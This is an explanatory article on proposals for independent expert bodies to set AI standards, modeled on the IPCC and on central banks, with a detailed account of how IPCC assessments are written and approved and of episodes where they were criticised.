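# Independent expert bodies for AI standards: the IPCC and central banks as models

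## What independent expert bodies do and why they are proposed for AI

An independent expert body is a standing group whose members are chosen for their expertise rather than elected. Governments set up such bodies when a decision depends on technical evidence, or when politicians doubt that they or their successors will stick to a policy once it becomes painful. Two examples dominate writing about such bodies for artificial intelligence (AI). The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, reports to 195 governments on what climate research shows. Independent central banks, such as the US Federal Reserve and the European Central Bank, set interest rates without taking orders from the government. People who want a comparable body for AI cite both models, sometimes together, although the two do very different work.

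The argument for an independent expert body starts with the fact that a few companies, which the policy literature calls frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose AI models, control access to them and do much of the testing. In the *Foreign Affairs* essay *The AI Power Paradox* (2023), Ian Bremmer, a political scientist who runs the consultancy Eurasia Group, and Mustafa Suleyman, then chief executive of the AI company Inflection, wrote that outside China, a handful of firms are the only ones that understand most of what they are building. They also warned of capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it exists to judge, and noted that the EU had needed a decade or more to write rules for the previous generation of internet technology.

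Elections can also make AI policy short-lived. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report on their largest training runs. His successor revoked it, and the government turned the federal AI safety institute into a centre with a different remit. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), which proposes supervising AI companies roughly as regulators supervise banks, treats this episode as proof that nobody can assume a government's goals will stay in line with safety goals. That somewhat overstates what one change of administration can show, and elections are meant to allow a new president to reverse an old one's policies. Still, a developer planning several years of investment has little reason to organise itself around a rule that may last one presidential term.

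### Four jobs

Expert bodies can assess evidence, give advice, set standards and enforce them, and AI proposals often don't distinguish between these four kinds of work. If the worry is that a chatbot might help an amateur make a dangerous virus, assessment means working out what the existing studies show about that and how sure anyone can be. Assessment is not binding. Advice means recommending a course of action, for instance to a minister. Setting a standard means writing down what a developer must do or demonstrate, such as reaching a particular score on a particular test before release. Enforcement means inspecting the developer, fining it, or stopping the release.

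Turning an assessment into a standard requires a judgement that the evidence cannot supply. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of proposals made since 2023, describes an example. The researcher Luca Righetti points out that a model which can answer hard questions about biology cannot necessarily help a non-expert build a weapon. He wants tests strong enough to convince policymakers that a model is dangerous, such as a randomised trial with novices. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil instead want the developer to produce positive evidence of safety. The two sides could agree about every test result and still write opposite standards, because they disagree about which side should prevail when the evidence is unclear.

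Compute thresholds are a cruder example. Many proposals would regulate any model whose training took more than a certain number of arithmetic operations. In the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues collected, that number ranges from 10<sup>21</sup> (Miotti and Wasil) to 10<sup>25</sup> (the campaign group PauseAI), a factor of ten thousand. The spread comes partly from the different duties each proposal imposes above its threshold, and partly from how much risk and lost progress each author will accept.

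The IPCC assesses existing research but does none of its own, and it does not tell governments what to do. Central banks, by contrast, set interest rates, and many also write rules for commercial banks and punish those that break them. The IPCC met climate negotiators' need for a common account of the facts. Central banks got their independence largely because of a problem economists call time inconsistency. A government gains by promising low inflation and gains again by breaking the promise, so nobody believes it. Another report does not help when a government knows the facts but will not act on them, and a body that makes rules still needs agreed facts to base them on.

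Bremmer and Suleyman proposed an IPCC-like panel to establish the facts and a separate "Geotechnology Stability Board" to respond to crises. Their plan, summarized in Eurasia Group's *3 Governance Regimes for AI* (2023), also includes an arms-control arrangement between the United States and China. They modeled the board on central banks and the Financial Stability Board, a forum of central bankers, finance ministries and regulators. Their essay would let the new board take a dangerous open-source model offline or direct national authorities to do so. That is much more power than is held by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators but cannot legally bind them.

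*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), whose eleven authors included staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, sorts these functions more systematically. A "Commission on Frontier AI" would build consensus on risks, and a separate "Advanced AI Governance Organization" would set standards, help implement them and possibly monitor compliance. The separation is useful because Ho and colleagues expected the two bodies to fail in different ways. The commission would struggle with politicisation and a thin research base, while the standard-setter would struggle to get states to join and to keep up with the technology. They listed existing international efforts on consensus and standards, but none on monitoring compliance.

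One argument for separating assessment from rule-making comes from the history of scientific panels. The UN's committee on atomic radiation, UNSCEAR, has assessed the effects of radiation since 1955 but has no power to regulate. Bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency use its findings to shape safety standards. In *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, a United Nations University brief, Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025) conclude from this and similar panels that the separation "consistently enhances credibility". However, they compare scientific panels only with one another, not with institutions that do both jobs. Central banks, for example, both forecast inflation and set interest rates, and investors still take their forecasts seriously. The brief also acknowledges a drawback of separation, which is that UNSCEAR depends entirely on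 others to act on its findings.

The proposals of 2026 lean towards rules. According to an article in Lawfare, one scholar proposed an industry self-regulator under federal supervision in April, and by July a draft of the idea was under White House review. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) would have government set binding standards on a fixed cycle, issue the penalties and carry out the main checks itself, with accredited private verifiers added later. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) describes a small foundation at the opposite extreme. It would ask named organisations who controls their AI systems and publish a judgement on whether the answers hold up, but it would not regulate, test models or write standards.

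### Independent of whom, and in what

A body can have formal independence, granted by law, without actual independence, which is how far it works without direction from politicians or industry. Formal independence is easy to draft. Aipolis' *A civic framework for the age of AI*, one individual's proposal from April 2026, borrows central-bank protections for an AI safety commission in a couple of lines: seven members, staggered fourteen-year terms, its own funding, and for-cause removal, meaning that nobody can dismiss a member merely for disagreeing. Such a commission might still not withstand pressure from an angry president. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the British government, lacks even formal independence. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), the institute has no basis in legislation, cannot block a release it considers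 unsafe, and saw its mandate shift twice in fifteen months. Its staff may choose their own methods from day to day, but only as long as ministers don't intervene.

More independence from states tends to mean less independence from industry, and vice versa, because an expert body has to get its money from somewhere. The Technology Policy Institute (2026) considers the possible homes for an AI research body and finds problems with each. Governments can dismantle the bodies they house, as happened to the US AI Safety Institute in under two years. Bodies that depend on industry money drift towards consensus. Universities have politics too, as when Oxford closed its Future of Humanity Institute in 2024. *Who Can Say No?* tests a body's independence by asking who can remove its members and who pays them.

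Independence from the state matters even when the state is the regulator. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a study of AI in policing, calls for a body independent of vendors, the police, and the parts of government that have staked their reputation on AI making public services more productive. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* raises the possibility that a regulator with real power over AI companies could use safety reporting to spy on their capabilities, demand backdoors, or punish firms that fall out of political favour. Most proposals focus on preventing companies from capturing the regulator and offer little protection against these abuses.

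Central banking adds a distinction between goal independence and instrument independence. A body with goal independence chooses its own objective, while one with instrument independence chooses only how to meet an objective set by others. The Bank of England has instrument independence, since the government sets the inflation target and the Bank sets the interest rate. In AI, the equivalent would be a legislature that decides how much risk is tolerable and an expert body that decides which tests and safeguards keep developers within that limit. This would partly answer the democratic objection to expert rule. It is compatible with OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* (June 2026), which holds that choices about frontier AI belong to democratic processes, informed by technical understanding. The difficulty is that nobody has yet defined a tolerable risk of catastrophe in a way that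 would let a court or parliament check whether the experts had met it, whereas an inflation target is one number that anyone can check afterwards.

### Relevance, credibility and legitimacy

An expert body needs more than independence to be listened to. The standard account of what it needs comes from research on environmental science by a Harvard-based group around David Cash and William Clark. The group published a working paper, *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (2002), and then a journal article, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003). They found that scientific information influences decisions when its audience judges it to be salient, credible and legitimate all at once. Information is salient if it is relevant to a choice the audience faces, credible if it is scientifically plausible and technically adequate, and legitimate if the process that produced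 it is unbiased, fair, and attentive to the interests of the people affected.

An assessment can fail by falling short on just one of these. The Global Biodiversity Assessment of the 1990s answered questions that held little interest for the parties to the biodiversity convention, and they largely ignored it. The early IPCC worked hard on peer review and vetting participants, which helped its credibility, but developing countries then complained that their scientists and perspectives were missing.

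Efforts to make an expert body more useful, credible and fair can conflict. When officials help choose the questions, the answers become more useful to them, but outsiders start to suspect political influence on the science. Scientists can protect their credibility by excluding officials, but may then answer questions that are of little use to anyone. Excluding sceptics and non-mainstream experts also protects credibility, but makes the process less fair. Widening the membership to make the process fairer can blur the body's focus or make the science look like a negotiation.

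Cash and colleagues do not think the conflict is inevitable. In south-west Nebraska, farmers and water managers wanted a model of the aquifer they were draining. The farmers supplied the questions, such as what would happen if pumping were capped or if they switched from corn to wheat. Federal and university scientists built the model and kept it under peer review. A local district manager and a county agricultural agent acted as go-betweens and answered to both groups. In the late 1990s, several Texas districts that lacked such ties were ready to regulate pumping but did not have the evidence to persuade their constituents.

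This is good evidence that the three qualities matter, but weaker evidence about how to achieve them. The working paper compares four areas (water, El Niño forecasting, crop research and fisheries), and *Volcano alert level systems*, a 2018 paper on eruption warnings, counts more than thirty cases behind the journal version. The researchers say they have no formula for balancing the qualities, and they do not try to locate the thresholds. Whenever governments ignore a report, it is therefore possible to find, in hindsight, a quality that it lacked. For example, the United States, Canada and Australia rejected the international agricultural assessment of 2005–2008, which involved over 400 experts. They may have done so because the process was unfair to them, or only because they disliked a conclusion that criticised industrial farming, in which case no improvement in procedure would have helped.

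The same trade-off between relevance and legitimacy has already appeared in AI. Kristina Fort, whose work Scholefield and colleagues summarise, recommends that government AI safety institutes write technical standards themselves, because their expertise would let them move faster than the international standards organisations. AI changes within months, so standards depend heavily on speed to stay relevant. Fort accepts, however, that people may see the institutes as a less legitimate source of standards.

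### The proposals of 2023

The idea of an IPCC for AI took shape over a few months in 2023. That spring, OpenAI's founders had suggested an international agency for AI like the one for nuclear energy. Bremmer and Suleyman's essay followed in August. *Building Blocks for AI Governance* (Bremmer and Suleyman, 2023) records that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, called for an IPCC-like body at that year's G20 summit in New Delhi. On 19 October, two weeks before the first international AI safety summit in Britain, Suleyman and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, published *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (2023) in the *Financial Times*. They argued that lawmakers lacked a basic understanding of what AI is and how fast it is moving, and needed one before they rushed into "over-regulating".

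Eight days later the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, published the design in Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023), *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*. Its seven authors included Schmidt, Bremmer and Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic. The panel would regularly evaluate what AI systems can do, where they are heading, what risks they pose and when particular milestones might arrive. It would start purely as a fact-finding body, cover only safety and security, and have no regulatory or policymaking authority. It would protect companies' intellectual property so that they felt comfortable sharing detailed information, and it would need stable funding.

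Suleyman and Schmidt's proposal differs from the IPCC in who controls the panel and what evidence it can use. It would put computer scientists in charge "rather than political appointees or diplomats". In the IPCC, governments nominate the experts and approve the summary line by line, which Velasco and colleagues credit with securing political buy-in. The AI proposal lacks this way of tying governments to the result. IPCC authors can also draw on a large published literature, whereas an AI panel would depend on what companies chose to show it. Suleyman and Schmidt hoped that a trusted body would create expectations of openness even without legal powers, and that it could use public information where it could not get access. Such a panel would know least about unreleased models, where governments most need help.

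The design also contains a tension over how far the panel's fact-finding should go. The *Financial Times* article says the panel would not do primary research, to avoid conflicts of interest. In the Carnegie text, the panel would help produce new metrics where agreed ones are missing and advance internationally recognised benchmarks. A benchmark that regulators everywhere recognise is close to being a standard, and the firms whose models it ranks would have good reason to care who wrote it.

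The paper left funding, international buy-in, governance structure and protection from political controversy for further discussion. By March 2024, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) judged that the search for a single global institution had faded and that there were too many different problems, actors and rivalries for one body to handle. The narrower idea of a scientific panel persisted, and the United Nations created one in 2025.

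## How the IPCC produces an assessment

The IPCC is a panel of governments. Their delegates decide which reports to commission, elect the people who run them and endorse the results. The IPCC recruits volunteer scientists to write each report. Every five to eight years it completes a full assessment of climate research in three volumes, one from each of its working groups. Working Group I covers the physical science, Working Group II the effects of warming and how to adapt to them, and Working Group III ways to cut emissions.

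Governments approved Working Group I's volume of the Sixth Assessment in August 2021. *Summary of the 54th Session of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Bansard, Eni-ibukun and Davenport, 2021), from a reporting service on environmental talks, records which country asked for what, so this volume is a good one to follow. The volume also shows the process at its smoothest. One experienced delegate called it "the easiest one" of the three, since the other two bear much more directly on what governments have to do.

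### The outline and the authors

In October 2015 governments elected the bureau, the group of climate experts who lead an assessment. Working Group I had two co-chairs, Valérie Masson-Delmotte of France and Panmao Zhai of China, and seven vice-chairs. Under the rules in the IPCC's *Appendix A to the Principles Governing IPCC Work* (2013), a meeting of experts then drafts an outline, and governments decide whether to go ahead and with what scope, schedule and budget. They approved this volume's outline in September 2017. (Agreement doesn't always come so easily. In late 2025, as the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) reported, governments still had no timetable for the Seventh Assessment.)

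Years later, everyone at the final session treats the outline as a kind of contract. In 2021, when India questioned the words "human influence" in a figure, Masson-Delmotte answered that they were part of the outline governments had approved. India also objected to the report's emissions scenarios, partly on the ground that the planning document had not called for them.

Nominations for authors opened in September 2017 and closed six weeks later. Governments, the bureau and accredited observer organisations could put names forward. *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel* (Hughes, 2025), a study for the designers of a proposed panel on antimicrobial resistance (AMR), reports that most candidates volunteer through an official in their own country. Some governments filter the list and others pass on every name. The bureau then chooses the authors. It may add experts nobody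 nominated, and it has to balance scientific views, regions, men and women, and newcomers and veterans. Governments therefore influence who is available but do not pick the team, although they review the result.

According to the IPCC, 234 people from 64 countries worked on this volume: 31 coordinating lead authors, 167 lead authors and 36 review editors, who check how the authors handle criticism. About 41% came from developing countries or economies in transition, and 63% were new to the IPCC. Under the rules, each team must have at least one author from a developing country and should normally have two or more. Bert Bolin, the IPCC's first chairman, explained early on that many countries "simply do not trust assessments in which their scientists and policymakers have not participated".

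These percentages probably overstate how evenly the work is shared. The IPCC does not pay its authors. Coordinating authors from rich countries often get a research assistant from their government or university, but those from poorer countries often do not. Hughes reports that some authors from developing countries drop out as the workload grows, though their names stay on the chapter.

### Reading and review

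IPCC authors drew on about 14,000 publications for the Working Group I (WG1) contribution to the Sixth Assessment Report (AR6). Chavelli's *Review of the references of the WG1 contribution to the AR6* counted 13,487 separate works in its reference lists, and Carbon Brief's *What 13,500 citations reveal about the IPCC's climate science report* found only about eleven in a language other than English. The authors may also have read works they did not cite.

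IPCC authors give priority to peer-reviewed work. They may also use reports from governments, companies and research institutes if they check the quality themselves. They may not use blogs, social media, broadcasts or results shared privately by a colleague. If they rely on a document that is not publicly available, they must deposit a copy, and any reviewer may ask to see it. Under this rule, an AI panel could use a company's confidential test results only if the company let outside reviewers read them.

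The authors do not have to reach a single view. If a minority position is scientifically valid but cannot be reconciled with the consensus, the lead authors must record it. Since 2011, everyone who works on a report has had to declare interests that might lead a reasonable person to question their objectivity.

Drafts go through three rounds of comment. Experts review the first draft, experts and governments review the second, and governments alone comment on the final draft of the summary. This volume received 23,462 comments in the first round, 51,387 in the second and 3,158 in the third, from 1,891 experts and 47 governments. The authors must answer every comment on the first two drafts in writing (IPCC 2024), an average of nearly 380 replies for each of the 198 chapter authors.

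Each chapter has two to four review editors, who cannot also be its authors. They make sure that the authors consider every substantial comment and that the text reflects genuine controversies. After publication the IPCC releases the drafts, comments and replies, so a critic can look up how the authors responded to an objection. The 47 governments were only about a quarter of the IPCC's 195 members.

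### Words for uncertainty

A summary for ministers cannot explain the statistics behind each finding, so authors use fixed terms. The likelihood scale below comes from guidance that the IPCC wrote for its Fifth Assessment and, according to the IPCC, kept for the Sixth.

| Term | Probability that the finding is true |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
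| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | above 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap because "likely" sets only a minimum probability. A "likely" finding may have as much as one chance in three of being wrong. In the 2021 summary, warming was "very likely" to pass 1.5°C between 2021 and 2040 if emissions were very high, and "more likely than not" to do so even if they were very low.

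Confidence has a separate scale, with five levels from very low to very high and no numbers. Authors set the level by judging how good the evidence is and how far the studies agree. The two scales can appear side by side. When Russia asked what "high confidence" referred to in a paragraph on hot and cold extremes, the authors explained that it described the human contribution, and that the change in the extremes themselves was "virtually certain". Authors may also state a finding without a qualifier if they regard it as established fact.

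### Line-by-line approval

The full volume is about 2,500 pages long, and its Summary for Policymakers is about 30. The summary is the only part that governments approve word by word. About 300 delegates did this over two weeks in the summer of 2021, by video link because of the pandemic.

The delegates first commented on a subsection in a plenary session. The authors then met separately, decided which requests the evidence supported and drafted new wording. Smaller groups worked on any remaining disputes, and the text went back to the plenary for approval. Governments ask for changes, authors reply, and the co-chairs preside. Environmental and business groups could once intervene too, but the IPCC restricted this in 1995, at a session where an American industry group, the Global Climate Coalition, appeared to be helping the Saudi and Kuwaiti delegations delay the proceedings.

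Government negotiation made the first headline statement in the 2021 draft stronger, though also narrower. The draft said that "human influence has warmed the climate system". Luxembourg, with support from France, Britain, Jamaica and others, wanted to add that human influence had "unequivocally" caused the warming. Saudi Arabia, China and India opposed this. The authors adopted the word, and in later talks "the climate system" became the atmosphere, ocean and land, the parts for which the link to human influence is beyond doubt. Saudi Arabia still objected to "unequivocally", and India argued that confidence differed among the three. Masson-Delmotte replied that the sentence was a statement of fact, the other authors agreed, and Saudi Arabia dropped its objection after a small edit. The published sentence reads: "It is unequivocal that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and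 land."

The heading of a figure about future warming caused a longer argument. The draft read "future emissions determine future additional warming, with CO<sub>2</sub> emissions dominating". India, Saudi Arabia, Brazil and Kenya complained that this ignored past emissions, for which the older industrial countries bear much of the responsibility, and asked for a mention of cumulative emissions. The authors refused because the heading was about additional warming, which they expected to stop once net emissions reached zero. They offered a different addition, and the final heading attributes future additional warming to future emissions but describes total warming as "dominated by past and future CO<sub>2</sub> emissions". The new heading is as accurate as the old one, but it places some of the responsibility on past emitters, which was the four countries' concern.

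The authors turned down many other requests. India wanted to call human influence the "sole" driver of sea-level rise, but the authors kept "very likely the main driver". Britain asked for the current rate of warming, which the chapters did not address. France pressed for a graph of greenhouse gas concentrations but got only a reference to one elsewhere in the report.

Live Science's *How are IPCC reports written?* describes the authors as having a veto over any text they consider inaccurate. The written procedures provide only that coordinating lead authors "should be consulted" so that the summary matches the chapters. In practice the authors' position is strong, because a summary that its own scientists disowned would be of little use. But they cannot keep an accurate sentence in the summary if a government refuses to accept it.

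### Relevant to policy without prescribing it

Many of the disputes concern a rule in the IPCC's *Principles Governing IPCC Work* (2013), under which reports should be "neutral with respect to policy" while still covering facts relevant to particular policies. Delegates usually phrase this as "policy relevant, not policy prescriptive". One way to satisfy the rule is to write conditional statements. For example, the 2021 summary states that holding warming to any specific level requires reducing CO<sub>2</sub> emissions to at least net zero, but it does not recommend a level to governments.

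The rule against prescriptive wording is harder to apply to single words. One draft headline described the effects of "strong, rapid, and sustained" emission cuts. Saudi Arabia, China, India, Brazil and South Africa called this prescriptive, and the final version refers to named emissions scenarios instead. Saudi Arabia and China made the same complaint about "deep reductions" in another headline, but the authors kept that phrase because researchers use it widely. The two cases don't seem to differ in principle. Bansard and colleagues observe that countries understand "prescriptive" very differently, and that many of the longest debates arose from this.

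Even the choice of scenarios became political. The report used five possible futures, each with its own assumptions about population, economic growth and emissions. India argued that the scenarios shared too few assumptions and were not the only way to look at the world. Other governments defended them as rigorous and standard in the research. The compromise was to call the scenarios "illustrative" and add a footnote saying that the IPCC takes no position on the assumptions behind them.

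### When governments do not agree

The IPCC works by consensus, which in practice means that no government present still objects. If it cannot reach consensus, the rules allow it to approve a text anyway, explain the differing views and, on request, record them. Governments also use the session's report to record smaller grievances. France had its request for a greenhouse gas graph noted there, and South Korea and Japan recorded rival statements on what to call the sea between them.

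More often, though, delegates rewrite a disputed passage until nobody objects, or drop it. ECO Magazine cites the 2014 report on cutting emissions, whose summary had a much shorter section on international cooperation than the longer technical summary. The magazine argues that deletion is a poor way to suppress science because it sends people to the full report to see what is missing. That is probably true of journalists and specialists, but a minister who reads only the 30-page summary may never notice the gap.

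The chapters themselves go through a less strict procedure, called acceptance. Governments agree only that the chapters as a whole are "comprehensive, objective and balanced" (IPCC, 2024), without going through them line by line. Apart from minor corrections, authors may change an accepted chapter only to make it consistent with the summary, and they must list the changes in writing. Wording that diplomats have negotiated can therefore enter the scientific text, although the underlying finding is supposed to stay the same.

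### Who pays

The IPCC costs its members little because other institutions do most of the work. Its parent organisations, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme, make regular contributions, and governments contribute voluntarily. A trust fund pays for meetings, translation and the travel of participants from poorer countries. The secretariat, at the WMO in Geneva, has a staff of 15 and does not help write the reports.

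Technical support units of five to ten people, one for each working group, coordinate hundreds of authors, check drafts and enforce deadlines. The developed-country co-chair's government pays for the unit, which has usually been based at that co-chair's institution. This protects the IPCC from depending on a single funder. However, Hughes finds that that co-chair's scientific outlook and research networks have tended to dominate the report, a bias that arises from where the staff work, without instruction from any government.

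### What government participation buys

Rajendra Pachauri, then chair of the IPCC, told a UN summit in 2009 that the world's governments had approved the latest assessment and therefore had "full ownership of its contents". The book chapter *Governmental Approval* quotes him, along with two later IPCC leaders who saw this shared ownership as central to the reports' influence. Approving a summary commits a government to a description of the facts, though not to any policy, and the government cannot easily dismiss the summary afterwards as the opinion of foreign scientists. Saudi Arabia disputed the word "unequivocal" in front of the authors and the other delegations, then let it stand.

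An agreed description of the science is valuable in treaty talks, where the parties would otherwise argue about the science as well as the money. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, gave negotiators the common basis for the UN climate convention of 1992. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, its assessments are a formal input to the review of collective progress held every five years. This success also gave countries more reason to fight over the reports' content, and Hughes describes how the politics of the climate talks now affects every stage of the IPCC's work.

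Government ownership of the reports is also more limited than Pachauri's phrase suggests. About 120 governments attend a typical plenary, but research has repeatedly found that only around 40 take an active part in approving documents. When sessions overrun, delegates whose travel the trust fund pays for have sometimes had to leave early. *Governmental Approval* adds that seeking text all governments can own may sometimes make a report less relevant to policy. The countries that speak least in plenaries often have no climate assessment of their own and rely on the IPCC's to set national policy.

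## Where the IPCC has failed or been blocked

### The false date for the Himalayan glaciers

The IPCC's best-known error was in a chapter, and chapters don't go through line-by-line approval. Working Group II's 2007 chapter on Asia said the likelihood of the Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 was "very high" if the Earth kept warming at its current rate. Many of these glaciers are hundreds of metres thick, and on average they were thinning by less than a metre a year, so they could not have melted in time.

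The chapter cited a 2005 report by the conservation group WWF, which had taken the date from a 1999 article in *New Scientist*. That article relied on comments by the Indian glaciologist Syed Hasnain rather than on a published study. The chapter's next sentence, on how far the area of ice would shrink, closely matches a 1996 report by the Russian glaciologist Vladimir Kotlyakov. But Kotlyakov was writing about all the world's glaciers outside the polar regions, and his date was 2350. The IPCC's rules required the authors to check the quality of WWF's report, but they evidently had not.

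Reviewers nearly caught the mistake. One pointed out that the draft had the glaciers vanishing by 2035, while the next sentence implied that a fifth of their area would remain that year. Another mentioned research showing that some glaciers in the Karakoram were growing, and the Japanese government asked how certain the claim was. The authors replied to the comments but kept the date, and the chapter's review editors did not stop them. Georg Kaser, an Austrian glaciologist, later said he had warned colleagues about the passage in 2006, but he worked on Working Group I's volume, and the mistake was in another group's.

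The IPCC then handled the complaint badly. In November 2009 India's environment ministry published a paper disputing claims of rapid Himalayan glacier retreat, and Rajendra Pachauri, the IPCC's chair, dismissed it as "voodoo science". The IPCC withdrew the passage in January 2010. It had no established procedure for correcting a published report.

That March, Pachauri and the UN Secretary-General asked the InterAcademy Council, an association of national science academies, to review how the IPCC worked. A committee under the economist Harold Shapiro reported in August. It judged the process a success overall, but found that Working Group II's summary attached "high confidence" to statements that were vague or had little evidence. The committee wanted review editors to ensure that authors addressed serious objections. It also criticised the IPCC for having no conflict-of-interest policy. Critics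 had questioned Pachauri's paid advisory work for banks and energy companies, although the accounting firm KPMG found no evidence that he had profited personally.

In 2011 the IPCC adopted a conflict-of-interest policy and a procedure for handling errors, and created an Executive Committee to act between sessions. The InterAcademy Council had wanted some of the committee's members to come from outside the IPCC. But Hughes describes a committee made up of the IPCC's chair, vice-chairs and working-group co-chairs, advised by its secretary and the heads of its support units, so insiders still supervise the IPCC's work.

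The conflict-of-interest policy came up again in Bangkok in March 2026. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–27 March 2026*, it was one of twelve topics the bureau had chosen for a review of the IPCC's rules, and the only one the legal officer thought would be best handled by amending the rules. Governments could not agree on how to run the review, so they postponed it.

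The glacier error did less damage to the assessment than to the IPCC's reputation. The date did not appear in the Summary for Policymakers. When the Dutch environmental assessment agency checked the volume's regional chapters in 2010, it found no error that undermined the summary's main conclusions. (It did find that the summary concentrated on harmful effects without making this clear. The agency also had to admit that it had itself supplied the volume's wrong figure for how much of the Netherlands lies below sea level.)

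### Too cautious or too alarming

The 2035 date exaggerated a danger, but Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues argued in *Climate change prediction* (2013) that climate scientists more often understate dangers, a tendency they called "erring on the side of least drama". Scientists value restraint, and a false alarm risks embarrassing a researcher more than an estimate that turns out too low. When hundreds of scientists have to agree on a text, the result tends to be cautious.

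Comparing old projections with what happened suggests that the IPCC underestimated some effects of warming, but it can't establish a general bias. Between 1993 and 2006 satellites measured sea level rising by about 3.3 millimetres a year, whereas the best estimate in the IPCC's 2001 assessment was under 2. Temperature, however, stayed within the projected range. Fourteen years is also a short time to judge a projection of sea level, because sea level varies naturally from decade to decade.

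The IPCC's treatment of ice sheets in its 2007 report is a better test, because the IPCC already knew about the problem. An ice sheet loses ice by melting at the surface and by flowing into the sea. In 2002 the Larsen B ice shelf in Antarctica broke up, and the glaciers behind it sped up within months. Glaciers in Greenland were also speeding up. Computer models could not yet reproduce this behaviour, so the IPCC left any future acceleration out of its main range for sea-level rise.

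That range was 18 to 59 centimetres of sea-level rise by the 2090s. The IPCC's 2001 range had been 9 to 88 centimetres by 2100, so a hurried reader could easily conclude that the outlook had improved. The 2007 summary stated that its range excluded "future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow". If ice flow increased in line with temperature, the upper end would be 10 to 20 centimetres higher, and the summary said even larger values were possible. But newspapers and planners mostly repeated the 59-centimetre figure.

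In *The Limits of Consensus* (*Science*, 2007), Michael Oppenheimer, Brian O'Neill and colleagues argued that the IPCC's search for agreement could hide uncertainty. Consensus had been useful for establishing that humans were warming the planet, they wrote, but policymakers now also needed to know about the worst plausible outcomes. If IPCC authors publish only the numbers they can all support, they leave out the subjects on which they disagree most, and the remaining range looks more certain than it is. They wanted the IPCC to give more weight to observations and evidence from the distant past where models were weak, and to report disagreements among experts.

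The IPCC's Fourth Assessment Report (2007) gave no upper limit for sea-level rise, which was reasonable because, without a working model, any limit would have been a guess and critics would have attacked it as one. The Sixth Assessment Report (2021) found a better solution, giving a "likely" range of 63 to 101 centimetres by 2100 under very high emissions and stating separately, with low confidence, that a rise approaching 2 metres could not be ruled out. A body that works by consensus can evidently describe an extreme risk, though the IPCC took fourteen years to find the wording for this one.

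Other critics accuse the IPCC of alarmism because its reports rely on an extreme emissions scenario called RCP8.5. *Factcheck* (McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather, 2026) traces the scenario's history. Researchers published it in 2011 to show what might happen without climate policy, and placed it at roughly the 90th percentile of the no-policy scenarios then available. It assumed an enormous expansion of coal use. The IPCC projected in its 2013 report that warming under RCP8.5 would reach about 4.3°C by the end of the century. Its 2021 report used a successor scenario with similar emissions.

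Some researchers called the high-emissions scenario RCP8.5 "business as usual", as if it were the expected future. Detlef van Vuuren, a leading designer of such scenarios, says this was never correct. Over the past decade, emissions have been closer to a middle scenario, and in April 2026 van Vuuren and his co-authors judged emissions as high as those in RCP8.5 to be implausible. The highest of their new scenarios leads to about 3.3°C of warming in 2100. They also dropped the most optimistic scenarios because the world can no longer avoid overshooting 1.5°C by a significant margin.

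In May 2026 President Trump claimed that the UN's "top climate committee" had admitted its projections were wrong. The IPCC replied that the new scenarios came from a separate group of climate modellers. McSweeney and colleagues explain that the IPCC neither designs scenarios nor decides when to retire them. This rebuts Trump's claim but does not fully answer the criticism, because IPCC authors choose which published scenarios to feature. The 2021 volume reported results for the highest-emissions scenario throughout its summary, even though its opening chapter described the likelihood of such high emissions as low.

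The charges of caution and alarmism can both be true, because they concern different parts of the calculation. An assessment can assume more coal than anyone will burn and still underestimate how fast the ice will respond to a given amount of warming. A scenario meant as an upper limit does no harm if readers know it is one, which depends on clear labeling.

### The figures removed in 2014

In April 2014 governments met in Berlin to approve Working Group III's summary on cutting emissions. The authors' draft included figures that traced emissions for four income groups of countries. The upper-middle-income group, which included China, accounted for much of the recent growth. Governments were then preparing for the talks that produced the Paris Agreement, and one of the main disputes was whether to keep the old division between developed countries, which had obligations to cut emissions, and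 developing countries, which did not. Delegations from developing countries objected to the income groups, and the figures were removed from the summary, though they remained in the chapters and the longer technical summary.

Robert Stavins, the Harvard economist who had helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, protested in an open letter after watching a small group of delegates cut his section of the summary by about three-quarters. They cut it because they would accept only text that made no government uncomfortable. Many of the delegates also represented their countries in the treaty talks that the section described, which he considered a conflict of interest. He suggested calling the document a summary *by* policymakers, but he blamed the procedure more than the delegates, who he thought were only doing their jobs.

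That July, *Science* published three articles by people who had worked on the report, and they disagreed about what had gone wrong. David Victor, Reyer Gerlagh and Giovanni Baiocchi defended income groups as useful for understanding changing emissions, and attributed the deletion to the coming negotiations. Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha replied that no way of grouping countries is politically neutral. A chart of recent growth in emissions draws attention to China, while a chart of emissions per person draws attention to rich countries, where the typical figure was about nine times that of the poorest. They thought authors should anticipate such effects and offer more than one view of the data. Ottmar Edenhofer, one of the group's co-chairs, and Jan Minx, who ran its support unit, defended government approval. They compared scientists to mapmakers and governments to the navigators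 who have to use the map, and argued that the two need to talk.

Dubash and his co-authors are right that the choice of groups in the chart had political consequences. That was a reason to add a second chart, but the governments deleted the first, which made the summary less informative, though not false.

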